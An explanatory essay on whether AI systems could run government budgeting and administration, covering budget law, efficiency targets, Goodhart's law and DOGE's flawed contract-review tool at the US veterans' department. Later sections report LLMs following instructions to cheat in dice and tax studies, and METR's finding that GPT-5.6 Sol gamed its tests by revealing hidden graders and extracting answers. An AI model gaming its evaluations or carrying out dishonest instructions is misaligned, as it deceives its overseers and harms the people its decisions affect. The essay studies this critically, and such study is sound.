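# Could an AI system run government budgeting and administration efficiently and without nepotism or prejudice?

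## What the proposal is and what a machine would take over

Governments raise money, divide it among purposes, spend it through contracts and salaries, and decide many individual cases, from pensions to building permits. Some politicians and entrepreneurs propose handing much of this work to artificial intelligence. In the simplest version, a government gives an AI system an efficiency target and lets it find cuts, allocate public money, award contracts and decide citizens' cases. Supporters expect this to cost less, and to be fairer because a machine has no relatives to favour and no grudges.

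The idea of using computers to help run a government predates current AI systems. In 1962 the Soviet scientist Alexander Kharkevich proposed a computer network to control the national economy, and between 1971 and 1973 Chile's government worked on Project Cybersyn, a computer system to support economic management. More recently, Albania gave an AI system named Diella the title of minister, and the US Department of Government Efficiency used AI tools in its reviews of contracts and grants.

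The United Arab Emirates has the boldest plan now under way. In spring 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, promised to move half of the government's sectors and services to AI within two years "for autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. He also said the government would assess ministers on how well and how quickly they adopt AI, which rewards adoption whether or not services improve. By late November the project had 17 AI partners, according to Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* (2026).

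Most governments have gone less far. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, studied 200 uses of AI across 11 functions of government for *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*. It found the most uses in public services, justice and civic participation, and relatively few in tax administration and civil service reform. Procurement and financial management were in between.

An official who handles building permits may be tempted to favour a cousin who owns land, or may hesitate to refuse an application that a minister supports for fear of harming their own career. Software has no relatives or career. It can apply the same rule in the capital and in a border town, and it can record every step for an auditor to read years later. *Can AI become a Silver Bullet for combating corruption and government inefficiency?*, a software entrepreneur's post on the European Commission website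 Futurium, claims that AI can already decide most retail licences and private construction permits impartially. Machines would do 90 percent of the work, and people would do the rest, reviewing decisions and hearing applicants who disagree. The only support given for the 90 percent figure is research by the entrepreneur's own company, which sells AI tools for this market.

The Decoder's *The UAE wants half its government run by autonomous AI agents* objects that such systems still make errors and can amplify biases in their training data, and that they would face little oversight in the Emirates. Whether these objections outweigh the appeal depends a good deal on which task the government hands over.

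### The budget cycle and who may decide

Parliament Hub's *Parliament's Role in Budget Formulation* divides the roughly year-long budget cycle into four stages. In formulation, the executive drafts a plan; in approval, the legislature votes on it; in execution, the executive spends the money; and in oversight, auditors and legislators check how it was spent. The law gives different people the final decision at different stages.

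During formulation the executive can only propose a budget. Ministries submit bids, the finance ministry forecasts revenue, and ministers settle disputes. AI already helps with the groundwork. OECD's *AI in public financial management* lists uses such as finding patterns of underspending in past accounts and predicting future needs from demographic change. South Korea's budget system, dBrain+, connects 63 systems from 46 institutions and uses AI to detect financial risks, according to the OECD. Russia's finance ministry is piloting an AI agent that makes the first check of ministries' spending bids and leaves unusual cases to a person. A second pilot tests models for forecasting revenue, and a third would look for duplicates among requests for extra money, according to an academic cited in Infox.ru's *Минфин готовит ИИ к полноценной работе в бюджетном процессе* (2026). The finance minister,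 Anton Siluanov, is unconvinced that AI's role will grow beyond this. He said in January that forming a budget "needs a soul" and that he thought no AI could yet manage it, as KM.RU's *Силуанов* (2026) reported.

Only the legislature can authorise tax and spending, as OECD's *Effective budget oversight* explains, though legislatures use this power very differently. The US Congress can rewrite the president's proposal. In Canada and Ireland the legislature has no formal power to amend the budget, and in other countries on the Westminster model amendments are rare because the vote is also a test of confidence in the government. If a parliament declines to pass a budget, most OECD countries have a fallback. Germany lets the government keep spending at the level of the last approved budget, and Finland lets it spend for a time on the basis of the proposed one.

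A budget drafted by a machine would therefore be a proposal, with no legal force until legislators voted for it. The draft's influence would depend on how much they could change. Legislators who can rewrite any line can reject the machine's individual priorities, but when they can only accept or reject the whole budget, whoever drafts it comes close to deciding it. Giving a machine that job would be a much larger step in Ottawa than in Washington.

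Once the legislature has voted, the government must spend within the legal limits or ask for a revised law. It has some discretion, because it can use reserves and contingency funds without consulting parliament first. In Germany the government must notify the Bundestag of spending beyond the budget at least every three months. A machine that controlled payments would take over this discretion along with the limits.

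Audit comes last. Each country's supreme audit institution, such as a court of auditors, assesses whether the government spent the money for the intended purpose. The auditors report to parliament, often to a special committee, and parliament calls ministers to account. Software suits much of this routine work. Brazil's treasury uses AI to classify government spending and has cut the time this takes from 1,000 hours to 8, according to OECD's *AI in Government*. According to tportal's *Krenuo lov na Orbánovo blago*, Hungary's anti-corruption authority has developed a system that follows transactions in real time, but its head did not explain exactly how it works.

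### Contracts, posts and cases

Administration consists of the many smaller decisions through which a government carries out its laws and spends its budget. For example, a public body awards a contract, a department appoints or promotes someone, or a caseworker grants or refuses a benefit. A statute usually gives the power to make each decision to a particular body or official, and a losing bidder, rejected candidate or refused claimant can often ask a tribunal or court to review the decision.

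The difference from budgeting matters for the proposal. A budget weighs purposes against each other, hospitals against roads, and no statute contains the right answer. An administrative decision applies existing rules to a named company or person. Rules are easier to automate than priorities. The named person is also where most of the temptation lies, since an official can do a favour for a brother-in-law far more easily than for a spending category. (Politicians do manage to steer roads to their own districts through the budget, so the line is not perfectly clean.)

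### Efficiency, favouritism and prejudice

"Efficiency" can mean two things. Technical efficiency means producing the same public service at lower cost. Allocative efficiency means spending on the purposes that are worth most, which requires judging their worth. The Centre for Policy Development's *False economies* illustrates both with a road. A crew that digs with picks and shovels when machinery would be cheaper is technically inefficient. Building the road in the wrong place is allocatively inefficient, even if the crew wastes nothing.

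The possible gains look large. In its *Fiscal Monitor* of October 2025, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that the efficiency of public spending falls short of that in the most efficient countries by about 39 percent in low-income countries, 34 percent in emerging markets and 31 percent in advanced economies. It calculated that countries could get 30 to 40 percent more value for money by adopting the best performers' practices. The IMF measured these gaps by comparing what countries spend on health, education, investment and research with results such as life expectancy and years of schooling. The gaps therefore don't show how much waste an AI could find in a government's accounts. Some of the shortfall may come from weak institutions, which searching the accounts would not fix. The IMF also estimates that about a third of spending in advanced economies is unlikely to change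 in the short term.

Assessing allocative efficiency requires a judgement about what public spending should achieve. The IMF defines it as directing money toward programmes that promote growth. *Managing public expenditure*, an OECD paper, defines it more broadly as better outcomes per unit of spending. A hospice is a poor use of money under the IMF's definition. Under the OECD paper's definition, the answer depends on which outcomes count, and somebody has to decide that before any software can allocate the money.

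Nepotism means favouring relatives or friends in public decisions. Transparency International's *What is public sector corruption?* (2011) gives the example of Edith Cresson, a European commissioner in the late 1990s, who faced allegations that she had hired her dentist to write reports on AIDS research, for which he had no qualifications. Patronage means giving posts or contracts in return for political support, as when a mayor gives road repairs to a builder who brought in votes. A rule against hiring relatives and friends could catch a case like the dentist's but would miss the builder's, because patronage is based on an exchange of favours rather than affection.

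Prejudice means treating people worse because of the group they belong to, whether openly or through a stand-in such as postcode. A clerk who puts applications with foreign names at the bottom of the pile is openly prejudiced. A program that marks down everyone from a district where a minority lives can have the same effect, even if it holds no data on ethnicity and nobody intended it. So a machine's lack of grudges does not rule out prejudice.

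### Four kinds of system

The term "AI" covers very different kinds of software. *Using Artificial intelligence in Public Financial Management* (2025), by Delphine Moretti of the OECD, places them on a continuum from systems that follow predetermined rules to generative AI, which produces original output from its training. Four kinds matter for public administration, and a housing benefit claim shows how they differ.

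A rule-based system applies fixed rules written by people, such as paying a set amount if income is below the limit. A predictive model learns from past cases to score new ones, and might give the claim a high fraud-risk score because it resembles earlier frauds. A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and responds to instructions in ordinary language. It could summarise the claimant's letters and draft a reply. An AI agent is an LLM that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps, so it could look up the claimant's income in the tax register, write the decision and order the payment. A marketing-software executive interviewed in Khaleej Times' *UAE's 50% agentic AI goal explained* (2026) said that ordinary AI tools need a prompt for each action, whereas an agent works towards a goal it is given.

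Past failures and present hopes often involve different kinds of system. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts with a fixed formula. In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, the tax authority used a model to score applicants for risk. The Emirati plan would use AI agents. These would not necessarily repeat the faults of a crude formula, but the good record of rule-based payroll software doesn't show that they would work well.

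How far the advantages that supporters list hold also depends on the type of system. Rule-based software applies the same rule to everyone, almost by definition. An LLM may respond differently to two letters that state the same facts in different words. An auditor can use an agent's log to see which registers it consulted and what it paid, but may still have to guess why it refused a payment.

### How much to hand over

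Delegation means giving a system a decision that an official used to make. It can be partial. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) summarises a scheme by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens with four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each can be automated to a different degree, so a benefits office might automate all of its fact-finding but leave every decision to officials.

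Legal authority depends on the point at which a person can change the outcome. This table uses a building permit as the example.

| Degree of delegation | What the system does with the application | When a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Points out missing papers and likely objections | In every case, from the file |
| Drafts for approval | Writes a decision for an official to sign or change | In every case, from a finished text |
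| Decides subject to appeal | Issues the permit or the refusal | Only when the applicant objects |
| Decides finally | Issues the permit or the refusal, with no appeal | Never |

The largest practical difference is between the second and third rows. When an official must sign, they have a chance to catch a wrong refusal before it harms anyone. When the system decides and the applicant may appeal, the refusal takes effect immediately, and the applicant has to get it corrected, possibly without knowing that an appeal exists.

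Public plans are often vague about how much a machine would take over, but Bulgaria's is fairly precise. From mid-2027, its planned SIGMA system is to check tender conditions for criteria that favour one bidder and send suspect tenders back to the contracting body with comments, as the Bulgarian news site Actualno reported in *Радев планира да пребори корупцията при обществените поръчки с ИИ*. SIGMA would only advise, though its advice would be public. In the entrepreneur's permit scheme on Futurium, the system decides, subject to appeal.

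It is less clear how much the Emirati plan would delegate to AI. Sheikh Mohammed spoke of AI that can run a series of actions without human intervention, but by August Huda Al Hashimi, an official on the project, was using the line "Human leads, AI enables", ANI reported in *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). Mohamed Roushdy, a technology executive in the Emirates, told Computer Weekly in *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that 50 percent is achievable if it includes services that AI only assists. If those services count, the government could meet its target without delegating any decisions to AI. Roushdy also thought that trust, governance and accountability still held back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

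### Four claims

The proposal claims that a machine would save money, spend it on the right things, end favouritism and end prejudice. Some of these claims could be true and others false. Transparency International recounts that the city of Buenos Aires once found its hospitals were paying widely different prices for identical needles, syringes and X-ray film, which raised suspicions of corruption. Software that compared prices and bought from the cheapest reliable supplier could plausibly have saved money and removed an opportunity for favouritism. But it could not have determined whether the city needed the X-ray film more than it needed nurses. And if the city had then used a model to rank patients for treatment, buying syringes honestly would not have been evidence that the ranking treated poor districts fairly.

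Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. Comparing accounts from before and after the system is introduced can test the first, provided that they include the cost of the system and of correcting its mistakes. Accounts can't settle the second until someone has said what the money is meant to achieve. To test the third, an investigator has to look at who wins contracts and posts, and at their ties to the people who choose the system, write its instructions and grant exceptions to it, because those people could still favour their relatives. To test the fourth, an investigator has to compare how the system treats different groups, including groups that don't appear in its data.

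## Setting the efficiency target

Software that searches for savings needs an objective function, a formula that scores every outcome so that the software can compare options. Suppose a city asks for the best way to run its libraries on a fixed budget. One plan keeps twelve branches open for short hours, and another keeps six open until late. A program can estimate the cost of each plan and the number of visits it would bring, but to rank the plans it also needs a rule for whether a pensioner's short walk to a branch counts for more than a student's evening at a desk.

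An instruction to "be efficient" doesn't specify which output to increase or preserve with fewer resources. Wildavsky (1967), in *PPBS*, contrasted "pure efficiency", which is close to technical efficiency because the objective stays fixed, with "mixed efficiency", in which the analyst changes the objective to suit the money available. A machine told only to be efficient could do either. It could repair the same roads for less money or decide that fewer roads need repair, and the accounts would show a saving in both cases.

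An official told to "find waste" fills the gaps in that order with law, custom and a sense of what would cause an outcry. An LLM given the same order will return a list based on what its training suggests people usually mean by waste. The AI tool that reviewed contracts for the US Department of Veterans Affairs in 2025 had to make guesses of this kind. The list then depends on an objective that nobody wrote down and that may change when the supplier updates the model.

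### The budget as a sum

Written out, the task looks simple. A government has B dollars to divide among n programmes. If programme 1 gets x₁ dollars, it produces a result q₁(x₁), such as a number of operations. The weight w₁ is the worth of one unit of that result. The machine then has to

maximise w₁q₁(x₁) + w₂q₂(x₂) + … + wₙqₙ(xₙ)

subject to x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ B.

If each extra dollar for a programme achieves a little less than the one before, the best budget is the one where the last dollar adds the same value in every programme that receives money. Otherwise the government could gain by moving a dollar from one programme to another. (The formula assumes that programmes don't affect each other, which is often false. A new bus route may fill a clinic.)

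What a programme produces for a given sum is a question of fact, though often a hard one, and AI may help to answer it. Deciding how much weight to give each result requires a judgement about what matters more. Suppose another $1 million might pay for either 100 hip operations or 50,000 rural bus journeys. An AI system should choose the operations only if one operation is worth more than 500 journeys. Records of patients and passengers can inform that judgement but can't settle it. Two parties with different weights would correctly calculate different "optimal" budgets from the same facts.

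Economists have tried to set the weights by estimating what people would pay for each benefit. This works tolerably for things people already buy. But what people will pay depends on how much money they have, so a park in a rich district tends to score higher than the same park in a poor one. An analyst can correct for income, but someone has to decide how large the correction should be. Schmid, in *Economic Analysis and Efficiency in Public Expenditure*, finds conflicts of interest at every step of benefit-cost analysis, including the pricing of benefits and the treatment of uncertainty, and argues that only political choice can resolve them.

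Bromley (1990), in *The Ideology of Efficiency*, goes further and attacks the usual test of efficiency itself. A change passes this test if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never actually do so. Bromley argues that the test is inconsistent within economic theory and doesn't match what public decision-makers want from economists. A government could still adopt it, but choosing to ignore who wins and who loses is also a political choice.

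### Key's question and Wildavsky's reply

In 1940, the American political scientist V. O. Key asked on what basis a government should give a sum of money to activity A instead of activity B. Kelly (2005), in *A Century of Public Budgeting Reform*, recounts that Key thought neither economic theory nor the relative power of interest groups could settle the question. He concluded that the choice came down to "value preferences between ends lacking a common denominator". Key could not find such a denominator, but the machine needs one from the start because the weights in the formula serve as one.

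Aaron Wildavsky, the political scientist who distinguished the two kinds of efficiency, replied to Key in 1961 that a full theory of budgeting would have to be a theory of what government ought to do. He thought the crucial question was "whose preferences are to prevail", a phrase that Jones and McCaffery (1994) quote at the head of *Aaron Wildavsky, Incrementalism, and Defense Budgeting*. Wildavsky (1964), in *Politics of the Budgetary Process*, described the budget as the product of politics, in which agreed rules turn people's preferences into votes and vetoes. On this view, legislators bargain over the budget. A legislator who wants farm roads votes for a colleague's hospital and gets a vote in return, and neither has to say how many operations a road is worth.

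A budget reform therefore can't be neutral, because if it works, it changes who gets what. *Wildavsky on Budget Reform* quotes Wildavsky as asking, "Otherwise, why bother?" An AI system that allocated money would be such a reform, even if its calculations were impartial.

This account explains well how budgets come about, but it doesn't show that bargaining produces good ones. Children and prisoners, for example, have few votes to trade. A supporter of the AI system could fairly say that published weights would at least let people see how little a government values these groups. But somebody would still have to choose the weights, and every group that now lobbies for money would lobby for a higher weight instead. The bargaining would happen earlier in the process, where fewer people might notice it.

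### The planning system of the 1960s

In 1961 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and his comptroller, Charles Hitch, introduced the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS) to make these choices systematically. According to Brookings (2021), a US think tank, analysts began with a defence plan, identified alternative ways of meeting its requirements, and chose the cheapest. They compared programmes across the armed services so that they could consider all the forces meant for strategic retaliation together.

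President Lyndon Johnson extended the system to the whole government in August 1965. Johnson (1965), in *Statement by the President to Cabinet Members and Agency Heads*, said that it would bring a finer life to every American "at the least possible cost". Gorham (1967), in *PPBS*, reported that some people feared "cost-benefiters" with computers were taking over federal decisions. Havens (1977), who had worked in the president's budget office, recalled in *Looking Back at PPBS* an imagined computer that he called "the ultimate black box". The hope was that it would one day print out the division of money that gave the greatest good, a fair distribution of income, the most growth and the least inflation.

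He added that very few of the people involved expected it to arrive. Most knew they could calculate costs or benefits precisely for only a few programmes. In many cases people didn't even agree about which effects were costs and which were benefits. This is a worse problem for the formula than a dispute over the size of a weight, because people disagreed about whether the weight should be positive or negative.

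According to *Performance Budgeting* (1997), a history by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the Defense Department had used several hundred analysts and more than ten years of development, while the civilian agencies got less than six months. They had ten days to name an official in charge and another 20 to make tentative decisions about how to sort their work into programmes. The government created almost 900 posts for the system and trained more than 4,500 people, but by November 1966 Johnson was complaining that agencies weren't using it for their main decisions. The government formally ended it in 1971 with what GAO calls "remarkably little comment", though the Defense Department kept its version.

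The failure was partly clerical, because the new programme categories didn't match the accounts in which Congress voted money, so agencies had to keep two sets of budget information and reconcile them. Current AI could plausibly take over much of that work. It would help less with the other causes GAO lists. Congress hadn't agreed to the goals and lacked access to the documents, and some members doubted the results because the results depended so heavily on the analysts' assumptions. Some agencies warned that analysis could not settle the choice between health and education.

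The system's survival at the Pentagon fits Wildavsky's distinction fairly well. Defence analysts looked for the cheapest way to meet an existing plan, which is close to pure efficiency, while the civilian version was also meant to help choose the objectives. But the Pentagon also had far longer to prepare, and there is no way to separate the two explanations from the history.

According to Havens, budget officials kept asking for explicit costs, benefits and effects after the formal PPBS ended, but they did so within the ordinary budget process. He thought PPBS became effective just when people stopped treating it as something special. It therefore has a much better record of informing politicians than of replacing their judgement.

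### When a measure becomes a target

A government that agrees on its goals still has to measure whether it is meeting them. GAO found that earlier reforms generally did not allow for the difficulty of measuring outcomes, the results a programme is supposed to achieve. They often measured outputs instead, such as the number of cheques processed or students enrolled. When President Richard Nixon asked agencies for measurable objectives in 1973, one reply was "the abolition of crime in society". Police can count arrests more easily than the crimes they have prevented, so an AI system that needs a numerical target for policing will probably be given the number of arrests.

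Arrests would then be a proxy measure, a quantity that can stand in for the goal because the two usually move together. The British economist Charles Goodhart pointed out in 1975 that such regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. People now call this Goodhart's law, and usually state it as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Well-run benefits offices, for example, tend to close claims quickly, so speed is a reasonable sign of quality as long as nobody is rewarded for it. Once speed is the target, staff can close claims faster by rejecting every incomplete form instead of telephoning the claimant, which makes the service worse.

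In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled an employer who hires someone to divide limited attention among several tasks but can measure the results of only some of them. If the employer raises the reward for a measured task, the worker gives that task more attention and the others less. If the unmeasured work matters enough, the employer does best to pay a flat salary. The standard example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores and who therefore spends less time encouraging curiosity or teaching good writing.

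A flat salary works because most people will do a fair amount of unrewarded work from pride or habit. Optimising software lacks these motives, so if its objective gives no weight to careful listening, it will provide it only where doing so happens to raise the score. LLMs may be a partial exception, since training on human text can leave them with habits that nobody put in the objective, but a government would be unwise to count on habits it can't specify or test.

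Which method looks more efficient can depend on whether the target counts the cost of errors. In an example with invented numbers, an office handles 100,000 claims a year. Careful handling costs $60 a claim and gets 2 percent wrong, for a total of $6 million and 2,000 errors. Quick handling costs $40 a claim and gets 8 percent wrong, for a total of $4 million and 8,000 errors. The quick method saves $2 million but makes 6,000 more errors, so the two methods cost the same overall if each error costs about $333.

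| Cost of one error | Careful handling, total | Quick handling, total | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $6.0m | $4.0m | Quick |
| $100 | $6.2m | $4.8m | Quick |
| $333 | about $6.7m | about $6.7m | Neither |
| $1,000 | $8.0m | $12.0m | Careful |

A system set to minimise handling costs uses the top row, whatever the errors do to people. Adding the office's cost of correcting mistakes changes little. Suppose a correction costs the office $150, but only one in five people affected complains. The office then bears an average of $30 per error, and its books still show a saving of $1.82 million. They leave out the rent that a wrongly refused claimant couldn't pay. To include it, someone has to put a price on the harm, and that price is the same kind of weight as the value placed on a hip operation.

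### Goals, rules and honesty

A loose target can also attract people who would rather not know how a machine meets it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with dice in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025). Participants watched ten private die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reports to a machine by writing a rule for each possible roll, choosing a set of examples to train it on, or setting a dial between "maximise accuracy" and "maximise profit".

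About 95 percent of people were honest when they reported for themselves. The share fell to about 75 percent with rules, 50 percent with training examples, and 15 percent with the dial. A second study let people choose whether to delegate and found almost the same pattern among those who did. The researchers had to define honesty differently for each method, but their main findings held when they compared the reported rolls directly. Their explanation is that people who write rules have to spell out the lie, while people who set a goal can profit from it without describing it.

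LLMs also carried out instructions to cheat more often than human agents did. In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, some for human agents and some for LLMs. In the die-roll task, Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. Across that task and a second one about tax evasion, human agents complied roughly 25 to 40 percent of the time when told to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The LLMs complied about 95 percent of the time in the die-roll task and 60 percent in the tax task.

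These were small games played for little money with models that are now old, and the participants were not making government decisions. But the mechanism carries over easily to government. A minister can tell a machine to cut disability spending by a tenth without telling it to refuse people who qualify. An official given the same order might object, leak it or quietly ignore it. A government that replaces the official with a machine loses these imperfect safeguards.

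### Models that exploit their scoring

More capable AI models still have this problem. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had previously evaluated with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test or uses forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. OpenAI also acknowledges cheating and fabricated research results in its documentation for the model, according to R&D World.

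The model's cheating kept METR from reliably estimating its 50% time horizon, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains as the length of task that a model can complete half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded the attempts that involved cheating, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. A finance ministry that judged an AI system by its reported savings could face the same difficulty, with much less expertise in detecting cheating.

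The comparison is limited because the tasks were in software, and METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. We can't estimate from this result how often an AI agent in a benefits office would mark difficult claims as withdrawn to reach its target, but a government should expect a strong model to find such a route if one exists. METR also says that it may worry more if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection.

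### Three remedies

The most obvious repair is for the claims office to track speed, cost, errors and successful appeals together, so that a gain on one at the expense of another would show. To choose between methods, though, the machine has to combine these measures into one score, which again requires weights. Unmeasured work can still be neglected, and Holmström and Milgrom's result implies that stronger rewards for the measured tasks can make the neglect worse. Having people re-examine a random sample of cases by hand would help if the sample stayed secret, because the machine couldn't easily improve its score by handling only those cases well. Secrecy may be hard to maintain, since GPT-5.6 Sol went looking for hidden tests.

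A government can avoid some of the weighing of errors against savings by setting a hard limit, such as an error rate of no more than 5 percent. In the illustrative office, this would rule out handling every claim quickly, but a cost-minimising machine would still make as many errors as the limit allows. It would handle half the claims quickly, make 5,000 errors and save $1 million. The limit doesn't determine whose claims are handled quickly, so if appeals cost the office money, the machine might choose the people least likely to appeal.

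A limit built into the payment system is much stronger than one written in an AI agent's instructions. If the system blocks the agent from stopping a pension, the agent can do so only by finding a way around the system. Köbis and colleagues tried adding warnings to their LLMs' instructions, and the most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed directly after the user's request. Even that usually reduced cheating without ending it, and general reminders about honesty did less. So a written limit has to name the particular abuse, which means officials have to anticipate it.

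Neither remedy gives anyone the authority to choose the weights. A legislature has that authority and could vote on them, including how heavily to count a wrongful refusal. This would address one cause of the failure of PPBS, whose designers developed plans and measures apart from Congress. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 took a step in that direction by requiring agencies to consult Congress on their strategic goals. Published weights would also make it harder for a minister to give a machine a vague goal and then deny responsibility for the results.

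A legislature can vote on perhaps a few dozen weights, but a national budget contains thousands of trade-offs, so officials or the software's supplier would set the rest. Legislators may also find weights harder to agree on than spending. In a bargain they can support the same hospital for different reasons, but to agree on a published value for an operation they would have to argue about those reasons. A majority can also vote to give a minority's losses a low weight, which the system would then apply consistently to every case.

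## Finding spending to cut

Once a government has set its target, it can look for spending that doesn't serve that target. Officials usually review a few programmes at a time, because nobody can read every contract. An AI system can read them all in days and list the ones that might be cut, and somebody then chooses which to cancel.

### How an AI spending review runs

A review starts by gathering records. A contract file may run to hundreds of pages, and the opening pages often don't show who uses the service. Reading whole files takes more computing time but makes the software more likely to work out what the money buys. Prices and end dates are usually in a procurement database already, so an LLM rarely needs to extract them from the text.

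Someone then has to define waste. It could mean two contracts for the same service, licences that nobody uses, or a price well above what other agencies pay. Invoices, log-in records and price lists provide fairly good evidence of all three. Waste could also mean contracted work that the agency's own staff could do, but judging that requires knowing the agency's hiring plans, which aren't in the contracts. Defining waste as spending on purposes the government no longer supports is a political decision, much like the choice of target.

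The agency can classify the contracts with a keyword search, a predictive model or an LLM given written instructions. A search for "training" is easy to understand but will find both a leadership retreat and a course on using ventilators. A model trained on past reviewers' decisions will reproduce their habits. An LLM can distinguish the retreat from the ventilator course if the text describes them properly. The agency must also decide whether to allow the answer "can't tell", which avoids forcing a guess but leaves more contracts for people to review.

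The software then ranks the contracts it has flagged. Ranking by value puts the largest possible savings first, but any contract whose value the software has misread as far too high also rises to the top.

People who know the services should then check the list. If contracts are cancelled when these reviewers don't reply in time, a busy hospital can lose a useful one, but if contracts are renewed by default, waste continues. Reviewers also need to check some contracts that the software didn't flag, to learn what it missed.

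Cancelling a contract saves money sooner than letting it lapse, but it may incur termination fees and leaves less time for objections. Whoever makes either decision needs the legal power to make it.

### The veterans' contracts

In February 2025 President Donald Trump gave US agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, had about 76,000 contracts. DOGE sent the VA Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with nearly 15 years' experience but none in government or health care. He started on 17 March and wrote the first version of an AI tool the next day, using AI to help write the code, according to ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom that obtained the code and the contracts it flagged.

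The tool gave an LLM roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract and prompted it to judge whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the VA could do without it. The instructions were to spare "direct patient care". GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* describes how the instructions sorted contracts into levels by their distance from the patient. Bedside nurses were to be kept, while diversity programmes and contracts "multiple layers removed from veterans care" could be cut.

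Distance from the patient is a poor proxy for how much a hospital needs something. A surgeon can't operate without sterile instruments, but the company that maintains the steriliser never meets a patient. The LLM also got the distance wrong, putting a device for lifting immobile patients several layers away from them. The instructions didn't explain how the VA works or which contracts federal law requires, and the tool flagged a core part of the agency's own procurement system.

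The tool also misread prices, valuing more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Experts told ProPublica that public databases held the correct figures. Lavingia acknowledged the errors and said that VA staff later corrected them.

Some of the mistakes came from the older OpenAI models available to the VA. A current model would probably misread fewer prices and could easily read whole contracts. But it still couldn't tell from a contract whether the VA had anyone to take over the work. That was a serious gap, because the tool was used to find work to bring in-house while the administration planned to cut around 80,000 of the VA's nearly 500,000 jobs.

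The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica reported that the VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts overall, while Democrats on the Senate veterans' committee counted 655. ProPublica could confirm that at least two dozen of the cancelled contracts were on the tool's list. These included maintenance of a gene-sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments, analysis of blood samples for a research project, and tools to measure and improve nursing care.

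The VA had acted on about 1 percent of the tool's flags if only the two dozen confirmed cancellations came from its list, and about 30 percent if all of the nearly 600 did. Staff may have rejected most of the tool's suggestions, or they may not have finished considering them. Nobody has published an assessment of how many of the cancelled contracts were wasteful, so we can't work out how often the tool was right.

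The VA defended the cancellations by saying that its employees made the decisions. Its press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said that the career specialists responsible for each contract, senior leaders and contracting officials reviewed it in several stages. He also said the cancellations wouldn't harm veterans' care and would let the VA redirect billions of dollars to services for them. Lavingia also said that no contract ended without human review. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica.

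If that is accurate, the tool only advised, and a wrong flag mainly wasted some of a reviewer's time. But VA employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. In an earlier round of cuts, before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, and an email limited the justification to 255 characters. The later review may have worked differently, but the earlier round shows that a human check can be cursory. The VA could have settled much of this by publishing a complete list of cancellations with reasons. According to ProPublica, two senators said the list the VA gave them in May was "riddled with errors and inaccuracies" and asked the agency's inspector general to investigate.

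Lavingia also put a version of the code online, with Musk's approval, so that others could use and improve it. Some VA contractors then contacted him to find out how to keep their contracts or why they had lost them. Publishing the instructions let outsiders find faults in them, but it also let every supplier see what to write on the first few pages to keep a contract. A company that services boilers could mention direct patient care in its opening paragraph, and a tool that reads only 2,500 words might well count the contract as patient care.

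### Why half the flags can be wrong

A tool can judge nearly every contract correctly and still produce a list of flagged contracts of which about half are not wasteful. Suppose, using invented rates, that 5 percent of 76,000 contracts are wasteful, and that a tool catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It would flag 3,420 wasteful contracts and 3,610 that are not.

There are then 3,800 wasteful contracts, and the tool flags 3,420 of them. It also wrongly flags 3,610 of the 72,200 useful ones, and these errors are called false positives. Of the 7,030 contracts flagged, 3,420 are wasteful, so the tool's precision, the share of flags that are right, is about 49 percent. Yet the tool has classified nearly 95 percent of all the contracts correctly, so its supplier could honestly advertise it as 95 percent accurate.

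Precision is low because useful contracts are so much more common than wasteful ones. Five percent of a very large group is more than 90 percent of a small one. If r is the share of contracts that are wasteful, s the share of those that the tool catches and f the share of useful contracts that it wrongly flags, then

precision = rs / (rs + f(1 − r))

The share r is called the base rate. The same tool gives very different results as it changes.

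| Share of contracts that are wasteful | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13,680 | 3,040 | about 82% |
| 5% | 3,420 | 3,610 | about 49% |
| 1% | 684 | 3,762 | about 15% |

If the tool works, a government that uses it every year will cut the most obvious waste first. The base rate of waste will then fall, so a growing share of later flags will be wrong. Officials who learned to trust the tool in its first year would trust it too much by the third.

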